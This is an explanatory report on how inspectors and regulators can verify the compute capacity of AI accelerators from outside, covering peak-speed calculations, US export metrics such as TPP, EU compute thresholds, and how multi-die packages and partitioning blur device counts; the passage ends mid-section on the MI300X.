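# Verifying the Compute Capacity of AI Accelerators from Outside

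## What does it mean to verify an accelerator's capacity from outside?

Verifying the compute capacity of AI accelerators from outside means checking, without relying on their operator's word, how much computation they could perform. An accelerator is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of the computation in training and running neural networks. Examples include NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Capacity is the maximum number of operations the hardware can perform per second, where an operation is a single multiplication or addition.

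Suppose an operator reports 10,000 accelerators, each capable of 989 trillion operations per second, the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers. The site's total would be just under 10^19 operations per second. To verify this claim, an inspector has to check both the number of accelerators and their speed, since either figure could be false. Counting the machines is tedious but familiar work. Checking their speed is harder because an inspector can't determine it by looking at a sealed component.

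### The hardware, and a matrix multiplication

An accelerator does its arithmetic on a die (or chiplet), a single piece of silicon no more than a few centimetres across. A package is the sealed component that a manufacturer mounts on a circuit board. It holds one or more dies and usually stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them, which store tens or hundreds of gigabytes. Caches are much smaller and faster memories on the die itself. A number format sets how many bits the hardware uses for each number. For example, FP16 uses 16 bits for a number with a fractional part, and INT8 uses 8 bits for a whole number.

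Multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices in FP16 shows how these parts work together. Each matrix contains about 67 million numbers and fills 134 megabytes, more than an H100's cache can hold, so both start in HBM. The chip copies a block of each matrix into cache and passes smaller pieces to the registers next to the arithmetic units. These units multiply pairs of numbers and add the products to running totals. Once a block of the result is complete, the chip writes it to HBM and fetches the next blocks.

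Every number in the result is the sum of 8,192 products, so the job takes 2 × 8,192³, or about 1.1 trillion, operations. An H100 at its peak would need about a millisecond. Each input number is used in 8,192 products, but the chip fetches it fewer times than that because the cache holds it while the units reuse it. The amount of data leaving HBM is therefore a poor guide to the amount of arithmetic unless one also knows how well the software reuses that data. When a job is too large for one accelerator, several divide the matrices and combine their partial results over a network, a step called a collective operation.

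### Capacity and use

A capacity figure is meaningful only if it specifies a number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists NVIDIA's published peaks for the A100, the H100's predecessor. The chip reaches 19.5 trillion operations per second in FP32 on its general-purpose cores. On its tensor cores, the units reserved for matrix arithmetic, it reaches 312 trillion in FP16 and 624 trillion in INT8, which is 32 times the FP32 figure. An operator who reports 312 trillion and an inspector who measures 624 trillion could both be correct, because they may be using different formats.

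Use is the number of operations that the hardware actually performed over some period. The European Commission (2025) gives the link between the two in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*:

C = N · L · H · U

Here C is the computation spent on training, N the number of accelerators, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of each accelerator and U the average utilisation, the fraction of peak speed achieved. In one of the Commission's worked examples, training a model took 370,000 H100-hours. At 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

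Capacity is N times H, so capacity multiplied by time is an upper limit on use, and actual use is often far lower. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, puts the utilisation of language-model training at 20% to 60%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a far wider range across all kinds of workload, from below 1% to around 90%. The site with 10,000 accelerators could perform 10^25 operations in under 12 days if every chip ran at its peak throughout. At 20% to 60% utilisation, the same work would take roughly three to eight weeks.

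A count of operations also depends on whether it includes repeated work. Training a neural network alternates between a forward pass, which computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so operators often discard some and recompute them. The chip therefore executes more operations than the model's mathematics requires.

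Chips can execute many more operations than a training run requires. Erben and colleagues count about six operations per model parameter for each unit of text, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. If the operator repeats the entire forward pass, the chips execute eight. The European Commission tells providers that they need not count such recomputation, so a provider could honestly declare 10^25 operations for a run that executed 1.33 × 10^25. Power readings, however, reflect executed operations because, as Kimpson and colleagues point out, every executed operation uses energy. A verifier who compares a metered estimate with a regulatory declaration therefore has to correct for the difference. The problem mostly concerns training, since Baker and colleagues treat required and executed operations as equal by default when a finished model is running.

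### Who wants the check

Export-control authorities, such as those applying the US rule of January 2026, decide about a chip before its buyer has run anything on it, so they rely on its capacity. How buyers use chips could also come to matter to them. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how exported chips are used, it might meet its security aims without barring whole countries.

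Regulatory thresholds for training compute depend on how much computation is used. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must then notify the Commission, assess risks and meet other obligations. US Executive Order 14110 for a time required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%. It also counts every operation equally, whatever its number format, so a provider that switches from FP16 to the 8-bit FP8 can perform about twice as many countable operations in the same time on the same chips.

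Parties to an international agreement could want to verify both capacity and use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) observe in *How to Catch a GPU* that an agreement can set its threshold as a total number of operations or as a speed. The draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does both. It measures capacity in units of one H100 and defines any cluster of chips above 16 units as "covered". It also limits use by prohibiting further training of existing models beyond 10^23 operations, an amount that would take 16 H100s about 73 days at full speed.

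Even a rule that covers only how accelerators are used tends to depend on a figure for their capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre could keep a register of its work to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Suppose that the 10,000 accelerators are twice as fast as reported. The declared work then needs only half the hours that the register assigns to it, so the operator has the equivalent of 5,000 accelerators free for other work, and the register shows no discrepancy.

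### Lower and upper bounds

Evidence about a machine usually gives bounds on its capacity rather than a single number. The lower bound is a capacity the machine has been shown to reach, and the upper bound, if there is one, is a capacity it has been shown not to exceed. Kimpson and colleagues treat use in the same way, looking for the smallest and largest number of operations consistent with a power reading. The difference between the two is the work an operator could have hidden. For capacity, the important difference is how far the upper bound exceeds the reported figure.

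An operator might overstate capacity to sell computing time it cannot deliver, or a state might do so to look stronger than it is. A verifier can test the claim by requesting a large matrix multiplication at the claimed speed, then checking the answer and the time taken. A correct answer on time proves that the machine can run at least that fast. Repeated failure gives the verifier good reason to reject the claim.

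Under a limit on compute, operators are tempted to understate their capacity rather than overstate it, and demonstrations lose most of their force. An operator who wants a machine to look slow can lower its clock frequency, leave some of its arithmetic units idle or keep the fast machines in another building. The test then returns the reported speed, but this shows only that the chip can go *at least* that fast, which nobody disputed. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the general point that a state can prove it has a capability simply by demonstrating it, but would find it much harder to prove that it lacks one.

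To catch understatement, the verifier needs an upper bound based on something the operator cannot turn down for the day of the inspection. The silicon area and the maximum electrical power the site can supply are candidates. The bound must be correct, but it is just as important that it be close to the reported figure. If the evidence shows only that the site's capacity is at most three times the reported figure, an operator concealing two thirds of its capacity would pass along with an honest one.

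### What "outside" can mean

A verifier with no access to the site works from satellite images, electricity supply, trade records and intelligence. The draft agreement calls the remote sensing "national technical means". These methods do not require the operator's cooperation or honesty, but they work only if the operator has failed to disguise the site. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect only facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, which puts the site in the example at the limit of detection. Records are more useful for finding the chips' owners than the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15% of the chips. Whistleblowers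 can fill some of the gaps, though Baker and colleagues caution that this depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are.

Sensors at the site require the operator to let the verifier in. Inspectors can count the chips and leave cameras to check that they stay in place, which Scher and Thiergart think could begin immediately. They can also leave power meters, network taps (devices that copy the data passing between accelerators), microphones and thermal cameras. Kimpson and colleagues explain that the main advantage of sensors physically separate from the chips is that their readings reach the verifier without passing through chips or software the operator controls. The verifier therefore doesn't have to trust the operator's account of what the chips are doing, as long as the operator cannot tamper with the sensors or bypass them. For this reason, Baker and colleagues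 want inspectors to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. The sensors cannot show what the chips are computing. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a six-page brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, makes this point about add-on power and bandwidth meters, which can authenticate their own readings but not the computation behind them.

A verifier can test the chip by sending it a problem that it must solve correctly within a time limit. This is less of an outside check because the test runs on hardware the operator controls, even if the verifier times it with its own clock. The verifier has to assume that the answer comes from the reported accelerator, without help from a faster machine over the network. The result indicates the most the chip can do only if the operator is trying its best.

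The remaining kind of access is a signed report from the chip. The accelerator records its own clock speed, power and operation counts (its telemetry) and signs the record with a secret key stored in the hardware. If the signature also authenticates the chip's identity and the software it is running, engineers call this attestation. In principle this is the most informative source, and Baker and colleagues expect that on-chip functions could ultimately leave the smallest margins of error. It also requires the most trust. The operator must be unable to extract the key, alter the monitoring software or feed false values to the counters. The manufacturer must also be honest, and Baker and colleagues note that a chip vendor might collude with an operator, especially one from the same country. Scher and Thiergart point out that someone who steals the key of a chip that reports its location can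 make the chip appear to be anywhere. A thief could presumably falsify a chip's reported clock speed in the same way.

Kimpson and colleagues say that the tamper-resistant circuits and attested monitoring software that such reports need do not yet exist. Experts disagree widely about how soon they could. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates for hardware-based verification between states. The optimists expect production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists think it is impossible.

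## How is capacity turned into a number?

The capacity figure on an accelerator's datasheet comes from a calculation, and nobody has to run the chip to produce it. The maker multiplies three numbers:

peak speed = active arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × clock frequency

A cycle is one tick of the clock that paces the chip's circuits, and 1 GHz is a billion ticks per second. The chip's design determines how many operations each unit can do per cycle, while the maker chooses how many units to leave switched on and how fast to run the clock.

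### The H200's peak speed

The US government rewrote its export policy in January 2026 with the NVIDIA H200 in mind. Lockwood's online hardware reference describes the H200 as an H100 with more and faster memory, so the H100's published arithmetic speeds also apply to the H200.

NVIDIA divides the processor into streaming multiprocessors, identical blocks that each contain four tensor cores and a set of general-purpose cores. According to NVIDIA's white paper on the design, the H100 for high-end servers has 132 active blocks. The number of operations each block performs per cycle can be calculated from the older A100, which has 108 blocks and a peak of 312 trillion FP16 operations per second. The hardware news site Wccftech lists the A100's top clock as 1.41 GHz. Dividing the peak by the number of blocks and the clock speed gives 2,048 operations per block per cycle. NVIDIA says the H100's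 blocks have twice that rate in the same format, or 4,096.

The clock is less certain. Wccftech puts the H100's at about 1.85 GHz, which would make the peak 1,000 trillion operations per second, the preliminary figure in NVIDIA's white paper. The final figure is 989 trillion, and it fits a clock of 1.83 GHz:

132 × 4,096 × 1.83 × 10^9 ≈ 989 × 10^12 operations per second

This calculation is partly circular because the 1.83 GHz comes from dividing the published peak by the other two inputs. It shows that the numbers are consistent, but a verifier who wanted to confirm the peak would need to get the clock speed from another source.

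Chips made from the same die can also have different peak speeds. The full H100 die has 144 blocks, of which NVIDIA enables 132 in the high-end version and 114 in the version that plugs into an ordinary server slot. With all 144 running at 1.83 GHz, the chip would reach about 1,079 trillion operations per second, 9% above the official figure for the high-end version. The 114-block version peaks at 756 trillion. A verifier who has identified the die therefore also needs to find out which blocks are enabled.

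### Total processing performance

Operations per second depend on the number format, which is how an operator and an inspector could honestly report 312 trillion and 624 trillion for the same A100. The US export-control measure, total processing performance (TPP), largely removes this problem by multiplying the speed by the number of bits. The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls:

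TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations, as they do on datasheets. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. Tensor cores often keep the running total in a longer format, but this doesn't affect the score.

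NVIDIA's H100 datasheet gives 1,979 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 3,958 trillion in FP8. Both figures assume sparsity, a feature that doubles the nominal speed when the matrices contain zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. The bureau counts only dense matrices, where the chip has to do all the multiplications, so both figures have to be halved:

FP16: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

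FP8: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The results agree because halving the bit length doubles the speed. The A100's two figures are likewise both 4,992. If a chip's formats give different scores, the highest one counts. The H200's tensor cores also handle 64-bit numbers, at 67 trillion operations per second, but the resulting score of 4,288 is too low to affect its TPP.

The choice of dense matrices greatly affects a chip's score. If sparsity were counted, the H200 would score 31,664, far over the limit of 21,000 that the US government set in 2026 with this chip as its example.

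When a chip has several processing units, the exporter calculates a TPP for each and adds them up. This rule is open to interpretation for packages with several dies, and even for a single die. The H200's TPP of 15,832 covers only the tensor cores. Lockwood lists another 133.8 trillion FP16 operations per second for the general-purpose cores, which would add 2,141 points. A strict reader who treated the two types of core as separate processing units would get a total of about 17,970.

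The bureau wants the highest theoretically possible rate, and assumes this is the highest rate the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. TPP is therefore only as reliable as the manufacturer's claims. The 2025 rule partly guards against dishonest designers by requiring the factories that make and package advanced chips to presume that a chip is under the strictest control. They can drop this presumption if an approved or authorised designer vouches for the chip's figures, or if a trusted packager attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. (The H100 has 80 billion.) The factory can estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. This estimate may be far too high, but the bureau accepts it because a chip with an estimate under 30 billion is certainly below the limit.

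### Performance density and the control thresholds

A TPP limit alone would let a buyer assemble the same capacity from more small chips, each just under the limit. The export rules therefore also use performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. The H100's die covers 814 mm², so an H200 with the same die has a density of about 19.4.

Entry 3A090 of the US control list combines the two measures. A chip falls under the entry if it meets both conditions in any row:

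| Part of entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. These thresholds date from the January 2025 text. In a copy of the regulations checked in August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's filing instructions still refer applicants to the notes on that entry for calculating TPP.

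A designer could try to lower a chip's density by making the die bigger. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 needs more than 405 mm² of die area to get below 5.92, and more than 1,500 mm², nearly twice the H100's die, to get below 1.6. Adding cheap, older silicon to the package doesn't help, because the area includes only logic dies made on processes with non-planar transistors, the raised structures that advanced factories build.

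### The January 2026 rule and its laboratory test

The H200 scores more than three times the 4,800 threshold, and until January 2026 the US government's default was to refuse a licence to sell such a chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between the processor and its DRAM, the type of memory that HBM is made of.

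The applicant must report five specifications:

- TPP
- total DRAM bandwidth
- interconnect bandwidth, the transfer rate in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs, leaving out links to other chips in the same package
- the capacity of the DRAM inside the package
- peak power consumption at maximum TPP

It must also explain any changes to these figures since the product's launch. Exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total TPP that the company has shipped for use in the United States. The rule compares chips of the same model, so TPP cancels out and it effectively limits the number of chips. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), a critical memo from a policy institute, puts that limit at about 900,000 H200-equivalents at the time of the rule.

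An independent laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters and do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the deal beyond its fee. It can test a representative sample from a batch rather than every chip. It must confirm that the TPP, the two bandwidths and the memory capacity are "at or below" the figures in the application.

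"At or below" sets an upper bound, which a speed test alone cannot confirm. Suppose the laboratory times a matrix multiplication on an H200 and measures 700 trillion FP16 operations per second. This shows that the chip can reach a TPP of 11,200. The result is consistent with the declared 15,832, but also with a chip capable of 25,000 whose clock the exporter has turned down. To confirm a theoretical peak, the laboratory would have to establish how many blocks are active, how many operations each performs per cycle and how fast the clock can run, including whether new firmware could raise any of these later. The rule prescribes no test method or tolerance and requires only that the laboratory have the expertise to check the applicant's figures.

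This may not matter much for the H200, because the chip would have to be a third faster than declared to reach 21,000. The rule also covers only products that were already on sale in the United States, so a laboratory could compare the export batch with chips from the domestic market. This would probably catch an exporter who shipped a better chip under the H200's name. It would be little use against a new chip from a secretive designer, because the laboratory would have nothing to compare it with.

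According to IAPS, the laboratory is in the United States partly so that the government can collect a 25% tariff. The chips come from factories abroad, so they have to be imported for testing. IAPS also argues that the bureau has almost no leverage over how buyers use the chips once they reach China.

By August 2026 the procedure had seen little use. In February a Commerce Department official told a House committee that, as far as he knew, the department had not approved any sales (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*). China also had to agree to the imports, and PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) relayed reports in March that it had. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that exports so far were "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful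 H200 AI chips*, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company is understood to have a US licence for up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China.

### From peak speed to training compute

The European Commission's hardware-based formula, C = N · L · H · U (chips × time × peak speed × utilisation), turns a peak speed into a total number of operations. If a provider uses several kinds of chip, H is their average peak speed, weighted by the number of each. For 1,000 A100s and 3,000 H100s, the average FP16 peak would be about 820 trillion operations per second. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

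Most of the uncertainty is in the utilisation. The Commission's 30% margin is relative to the reported estimate, and the provider has to document its assumptions. If the other three numbers are exact, a provider that assumes 50% utilisation stays within the margin only when the true figure is between 35% and 65%. A provider that cannot be sure of this has to measure its utilisation or use another method. The margin also matters near the legal threshold of 10^25 operations, because a provider could report 8 × 10^24 when the actual figure is 1.04 × 10^25.

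An easy mistake is to take the peak from one number format and the utilisation from another. An H100 that performs 600 trillion FP8 operations per second is running at 30% of its FP8 peak, or 61% of its FP16 peak. A provider that multiplied the 30% by the FP16 peak would report half the operations it performed.

The Commission also allows an estimate based on the model's architecture, which for many large language models is about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A verifier with both sets of figures can check the reported capacity. Suppose the site with 10,000 H100s declares a model whose size and training data imply 10^25 operations. If training took 60 days, utilisation was about 20% of the FP16 peak, which is plausible. If it took ten days, utilisation would have been 117%. In that case, if the declared model size and data are true, the operator must have used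 a faster format such as FP8, or have more or faster chips than it reported.

### What a peak figure leaves out

The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP even though the H200 has more and faster memory. TPP is based on peak throughput, which assumes that every arithmetic unit has data to work on in every cycle, so it doesn't reflect differences in memory.

That assumption is demanding. A chip at both 2026 limits would perform 1,312.5 trillion FP16 operations per second and fetch 6,500 gigabytes per second from memory. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it would need to perform about 200 operations for every byte it fetched. A large matrix multiplication can reach this ratio by reusing data from the cache. A language model writing one reply at a time performs only one operation per byte, because it fetches each two-byte parameter for just one multiplication and one addition. The chip would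 then achieve at most 6.5 trillion operations per second, about 0.5% of its peak. Operators increase this by processing many requests together, so that each fetched parameter serves all of them.

The network also matters. Ten thousand accelerators in separate warehouses have the same total TPP as ten thousand in one cluster, but only the cluster can readily train a large model, because the chips must constantly exchange partial results during training. Even with good memory and a good network, the speed users achieve also depends on their software.

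The argument for tracking memory, interconnect and achieved speed is therefore that peak speed alone is an inadequate measure of what a buyer can do with the hardware. The US government has accepted part of this argument. Its 2026 rule limits memory bandwidth and requires applicants to disclose interconnect bandwidth, but does not limit interconnect bandwidth. According to IAPS, the rule limits memory bandwidth because higher bandwidth allows larger models and more efficient use of the chips.

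Each added measure has its own problems. Some accelerators, such as those made by Groq, keep their working data in memory on the die and use no HBM, so a low DRAM bandwidth doesn't indicate how fast they are. Designers can also move traffic from one category to another, which is why the 2026 rule requires exporters to count any memory traffic not included in interconnect bandwidth as DRAM bandwidth. Achieved speed is even harder to put into a rule, because it changes with every improvement in software and an operator can stay under a limit by running inefficient software during the test.

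Regulators have long preferred to measure peak performance because it is simple. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Bureau of Industry and Security considered proposals to include memory or interconnect bandwidth in its measure of computer performance, but objected that these alternatives were hard to define, among other drawbacks. Counting operations also raised a problem of definition. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced TPP after companies complained that the previous measure relied on the word "operations" without defining it. The bureau considered publishing a guide to the calculation but decided to simplify it instead.

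Simple formulas can still be unfair. The measure that the bureau was replacing in 2006 arguably understated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, compared with machines built from many ordinary processors. The usual complaint about peaks, that they overstate what users achieve, matters less for a limit on capacity, because a correct peak, unlike an achieved speed, is an upper bound whatever software the operator runs. Memory and interconnect figures seem more useful as separate limits, as in the 2026 rule, than as corrections that lower the peak.

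A chip's peak performance is hard to dispute when the regulator and the exporter use the same public datasheet. But Google designs its TPUs and runs them in its own data centres. A verifier that did not trust such a company's datasheet would have to establish the number of active units, the operations per cycle and the maximum clock speed itself.

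## What counts as one accelerator when a package holds several dies?

Multiplying the number of accelerators by a peak speed gives a site's capacity only if both figures refer to the same unit. An H100 package has one compute die and normally appears to software as one device. A server with eight of AMD's MI300X accelerators has eight packages and 64 compute dies, and its operating system may list 8, 16, 32 or 64 devices. An operator and an inspector could both count that server's GPUs carefully and get answers that differ by a factor of eight.

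### Why makers use several dies

Factories print circuits onto silicon by shining light through a patterned plate called a reticle. According to a post on HPE Community, one exposure covers about 800 mm², and a single die much larger than that is impractical. NVIDIA was already at this limit for the three generations before Blackwell, for which *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) lists dies of 815, 826 and 814 mm², the last of them the H100's. Blackwell has more than 1,600 mm² of silicon because NVIDIA joined two dies of maximum size. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* gives 104 billion transistors for each die, about 30% more than the H100's die, so most of the growth in transistor count comes from the second die.

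Cost is another reason to use several smaller dies, since a manufacturing flaw that ruins a small die wastes less silicon than one that ruins a large die. NVIDIA's dies also have many small units, so it can switch off a faulty one and sell the rest of the die. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) point out in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* that TPUs can't be salvaged so easily because they have a few very large matrix units. This may be partly why Google moved to two dies with Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* mentions only that the change makes manufacturing more cost-effective, while ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) adds that it frees Google from the reticle limit.

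Makers can also use a different manufacturing process for each type of die. The MI300X combines 5 nm and 6 nm dies, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD's CDNA 3 Compute Architecture* (2023). Moving the circuits for outside connections onto their own dies leaves more room for arithmetic. For Rubin, NVIDIA's successor to Blackwell, Patel and colleagues estimate that this frees 20% to 30% of the area.

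### How several dies can work as one device

Dies in the same package exchange data over a die-to-die link, which can be very fast because it is short. Blackwell's carries 10 terabytes per second, counting both directions, while the package's links to other accelerators carry 1.8. If the die-to-die link is equally fast in each direction, one die can receive 5 terabytes per second from the other. The package's memory supplies 8 terabytes per second, or about 4 for each die's half, so either die can read the other's memory about as fast as that memory can supply data.

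Two dies need coherent caches as well as a fast link to act as one processor. Suppose both dies have cached the same number and one of them changes its copy. If the caches are coherent, the hardware tracks the copies and prevents the other die from using the old value, so a programmer can ignore the boundary between the dies. Without coherence, the other die would go on using the old value unless the software managed which die holds which data and when to send updates.

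The work also has to be divided among the dies. When the MI300X runs as a single device, the system hands out pieces of a job to the compute dies in rotation, and AMD's *GPU partitioning* says programmers cannot choose which die runs which piece.

### Four designs compared

Blackwell has two compute dies in one package, and software lists them as one device. Tirumala and Wong describe the link between the dies as coherent. For Blackwell Ultra, a later version, NVIDIA specifies a shared cache and fully coherent memory access across both dies. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) provides independent evidence for the number of dies. The analysts found two GPU dies of nearly maximum size and eight stacks of HBM in a package taken from a Supermicro server.

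The MI300X has eight compute dies and four base dies, which contain the memory controllers and the wiring that connects everything. Each compute die has its own 4 MB cache, and all eight share a 256 MB cache. *AMD Instinct MI300X Generative AI Accelerator and Platform Architecture* (Smith and Alla, 2024) lists the shared cache as coherent across the whole device. This cache is attached to the memory rather than to any one compute die, so a request for a given piece of data goes to the same place whichever die makes it. By default, software lists the whole package as one device.

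Ironwood also has two compute dies in a package, but Google gives each its own memory space with 96 GiB of HBM. Software lists each die as a separate device, so a machine with four packages shows eight devices. The dies exchange data through collective operations, as separate accelerators do. Google says the link between them is six times as fast as a one-dimensional link between packages. That would be 1.2 terabytes per second if Google means a single link, or 2.4 if it means the pair along one axis. Both figures are well below the 10 terabytes per second between Blackwell's dies, and below the 3.7 that each Ironwood die gets from its own HBM.

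The older TPU v5p shows that this device count is a design choice. Like Ironwood, it has two TensorCores (Google's matrix processors) per package, but in the v5p they share one memory space and software treats them as a single core. Replacing 1,000 v5p packages with 1,000 Ironwood packages would therefore double an operator's device count without changing the number of TensorCores.

The TPU 8i, which Google announced in April 2026 for running trained models, has two compute dies and an I/O die. Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026) places a "Collectives Acceleration Engine" on the third die, which ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) identifies as the I/O die. In a photograph of the package, heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* counts two further chiplets in the upper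 corners and suggests that they may be there only to stabilise the structure.

heise online calls the TPU 8i's 384 MB of on-chip memory a cache. Google labels it Vmem, its name for the software-managed memory in Ironwood, and describes no coherent cache between the compute dies. Gupta and Mugazambi don't say how many devices software lists. They do say that code written for Ironwood also runs on the new generation, which would fit two devices per package but doesn't prove it.

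| Package | Compute dies | Other logic dies | Devices in software | Data shared through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 2 | none | 1 | hardware-coherent caches |
| MI300X | 8 | 4 base dies | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | hardware-coherent caches |
| Ironwood | 2 | none described | 2 | software-managed memory |
| TPU 8i | 2 | 1 I/O die, perhaps 2 structural pieces | not stated | software-managed memory |

The number of compute dies is a poor guide to capacity, even among one maker's accelerators. The TPU 8t, a training version, has one compute die and a peak of 12,600 trillion operations per second in the 4-bit format FP4. The TPU 8i, from the same generation, has two compute dies but a lower combined peak of 10,100 trillion.

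### One package, eight devices

The MI300X appears in the table with four possible device counts because its operator can partition it into several logical devices, each with its own share of the compute dies. It can run as one device with eight compute dies, two with four each, four with two each, or eight with one each. AMD's *GPU Partitioning Modes* gives the same options for the later MI325X and MI355X. Changing the mode requires administrator rights and an idle accelerator, but no change to the hardware.

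Operators have ordinary reasons to do this. They can run eight small jobs side by side without interference, or rent parts of a package to different customers. Keeping a job on one die can also save power and make better use of that die's cache.

The device count is a problem for verifiers because it depends on the settings and even on the software version. Before version 7.0 of ROCm, AMD's software platform, all partitions of a package shared one identifier, but now each has its own. On a server with eight packages in eight-way mode, with no change in hardware, a driver update would raise the number of distinct identifiers in an inventory from 8 to 64.

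The count can also be too low. If an operator restricts a program to two of the server's 64 logical devices, a verifier working inside that program would find only two. AMD also hides the partition mode from virtual machines for security reasons, so someone who rents a virtual machine with one MI300X device can't tell from the reported mode whether the device is a whole package or an eighth of one.

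AMD's tools provide better evidence on a physical machine. They list packages separately from logical devices, and all partitions of a package have the same hardware serial number. Only the primary partition reports the power of the whole package. A verifier who wants a hardware count should ask for these records, but they come from software that the operator controls.

Multiplying a count taken at one level by a speed taken at another causes serious errors, even when both figures are correct. An MI300X package peaks at 1,307 trillion FP16 operations per second, so eight packages peak at 10,459 trillion. If each package is split into eight partitions that appear as separate devices, an inspector who multiplied the package's peak by all 64 devices would get 83,674 trillion. One who multiplied the speed of a single partition, at most 163 trillion, by eight packages would get at most 1,307 trillion.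 The two results differ by a factor of 64.

### What NVIDIA counts as a GPU

Makers' own terminology doesn't settle the matter. NVIDIA names its large systems after the number of GPUs that its NVLink network connects. The Blackwell system GB200 NVL72 has 72 packages, each with two dies. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said at the company's GTC conference that calling the two-die Blackwell package one GPU "was wrong" because it confused the names of NVLink systems (transcript in Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*). He said that each die would count as a GPU from then on. The first Rubin rack was therefore named Vera Rubin NVL144, although it also had 72 packages. Patel and colleagues joked that by the same logic AMD could advertise a server with eight MI300X packages as 64 GPUs, which is how AMD's software already lists it in the eight-way mode.

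The new convention lasted less than ten months. At the CES trade show on 5 January, NVIDIA (2026) presented the rack as Vera Rubin NVL72. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), NVIDIA director Dion Harris said the company wanted to be consistent with how it had talked about Blackwell.

The old labels then returned with new meanings. In 2025 NVIDIA had also announced a rack called NVL576 for Rubin Ultra, a later version with four dies in each package. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, an analysis of the March 2026 roadmap, describe different systems under both names. If Rubin Ultra still has four dies per package, the numbers are:

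| Name | Meaning in March 2025 | Meaning in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | 72 Rubin packages, 144 dies | 144 Rubin Ultra packages, 576 dies |
| NVL576 | 144 Rubin Ultra packages, 576 dies | 576 Rubin Ultra packages, 2,304 dies |

A contract limiting an operator to "one NVL576" would therefore allow four times as many dies under the later meaning as under the earlier one.

Sales figures also depend on whether the seller counts packages or dies. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) reports that the four largest American cloud companies bought 1.3 million of NVIDIA's previous-generation GPUs in 2024 and had already bought 1.8 million Blackwell packages, containing 3.6 million dies, by March 2025. Purchases had grown by 38% if each package counts as one GPU, or by 177% if each die does. A verifier who estimates a country's stock of accelerators from such figures needs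 to know which unit the seller used.

### The MI300X and the export thresholds

The choice of unit can also decide how a legal threshold applies. The MI300X has 304 active compute units, each of which performs 2,048 FP16 operations per cycle at a top clock of 2.1 GHz:

304 × 2,048 × 2.1 × 10^9 ≈ 1,307.4 × 10^12 operations per second

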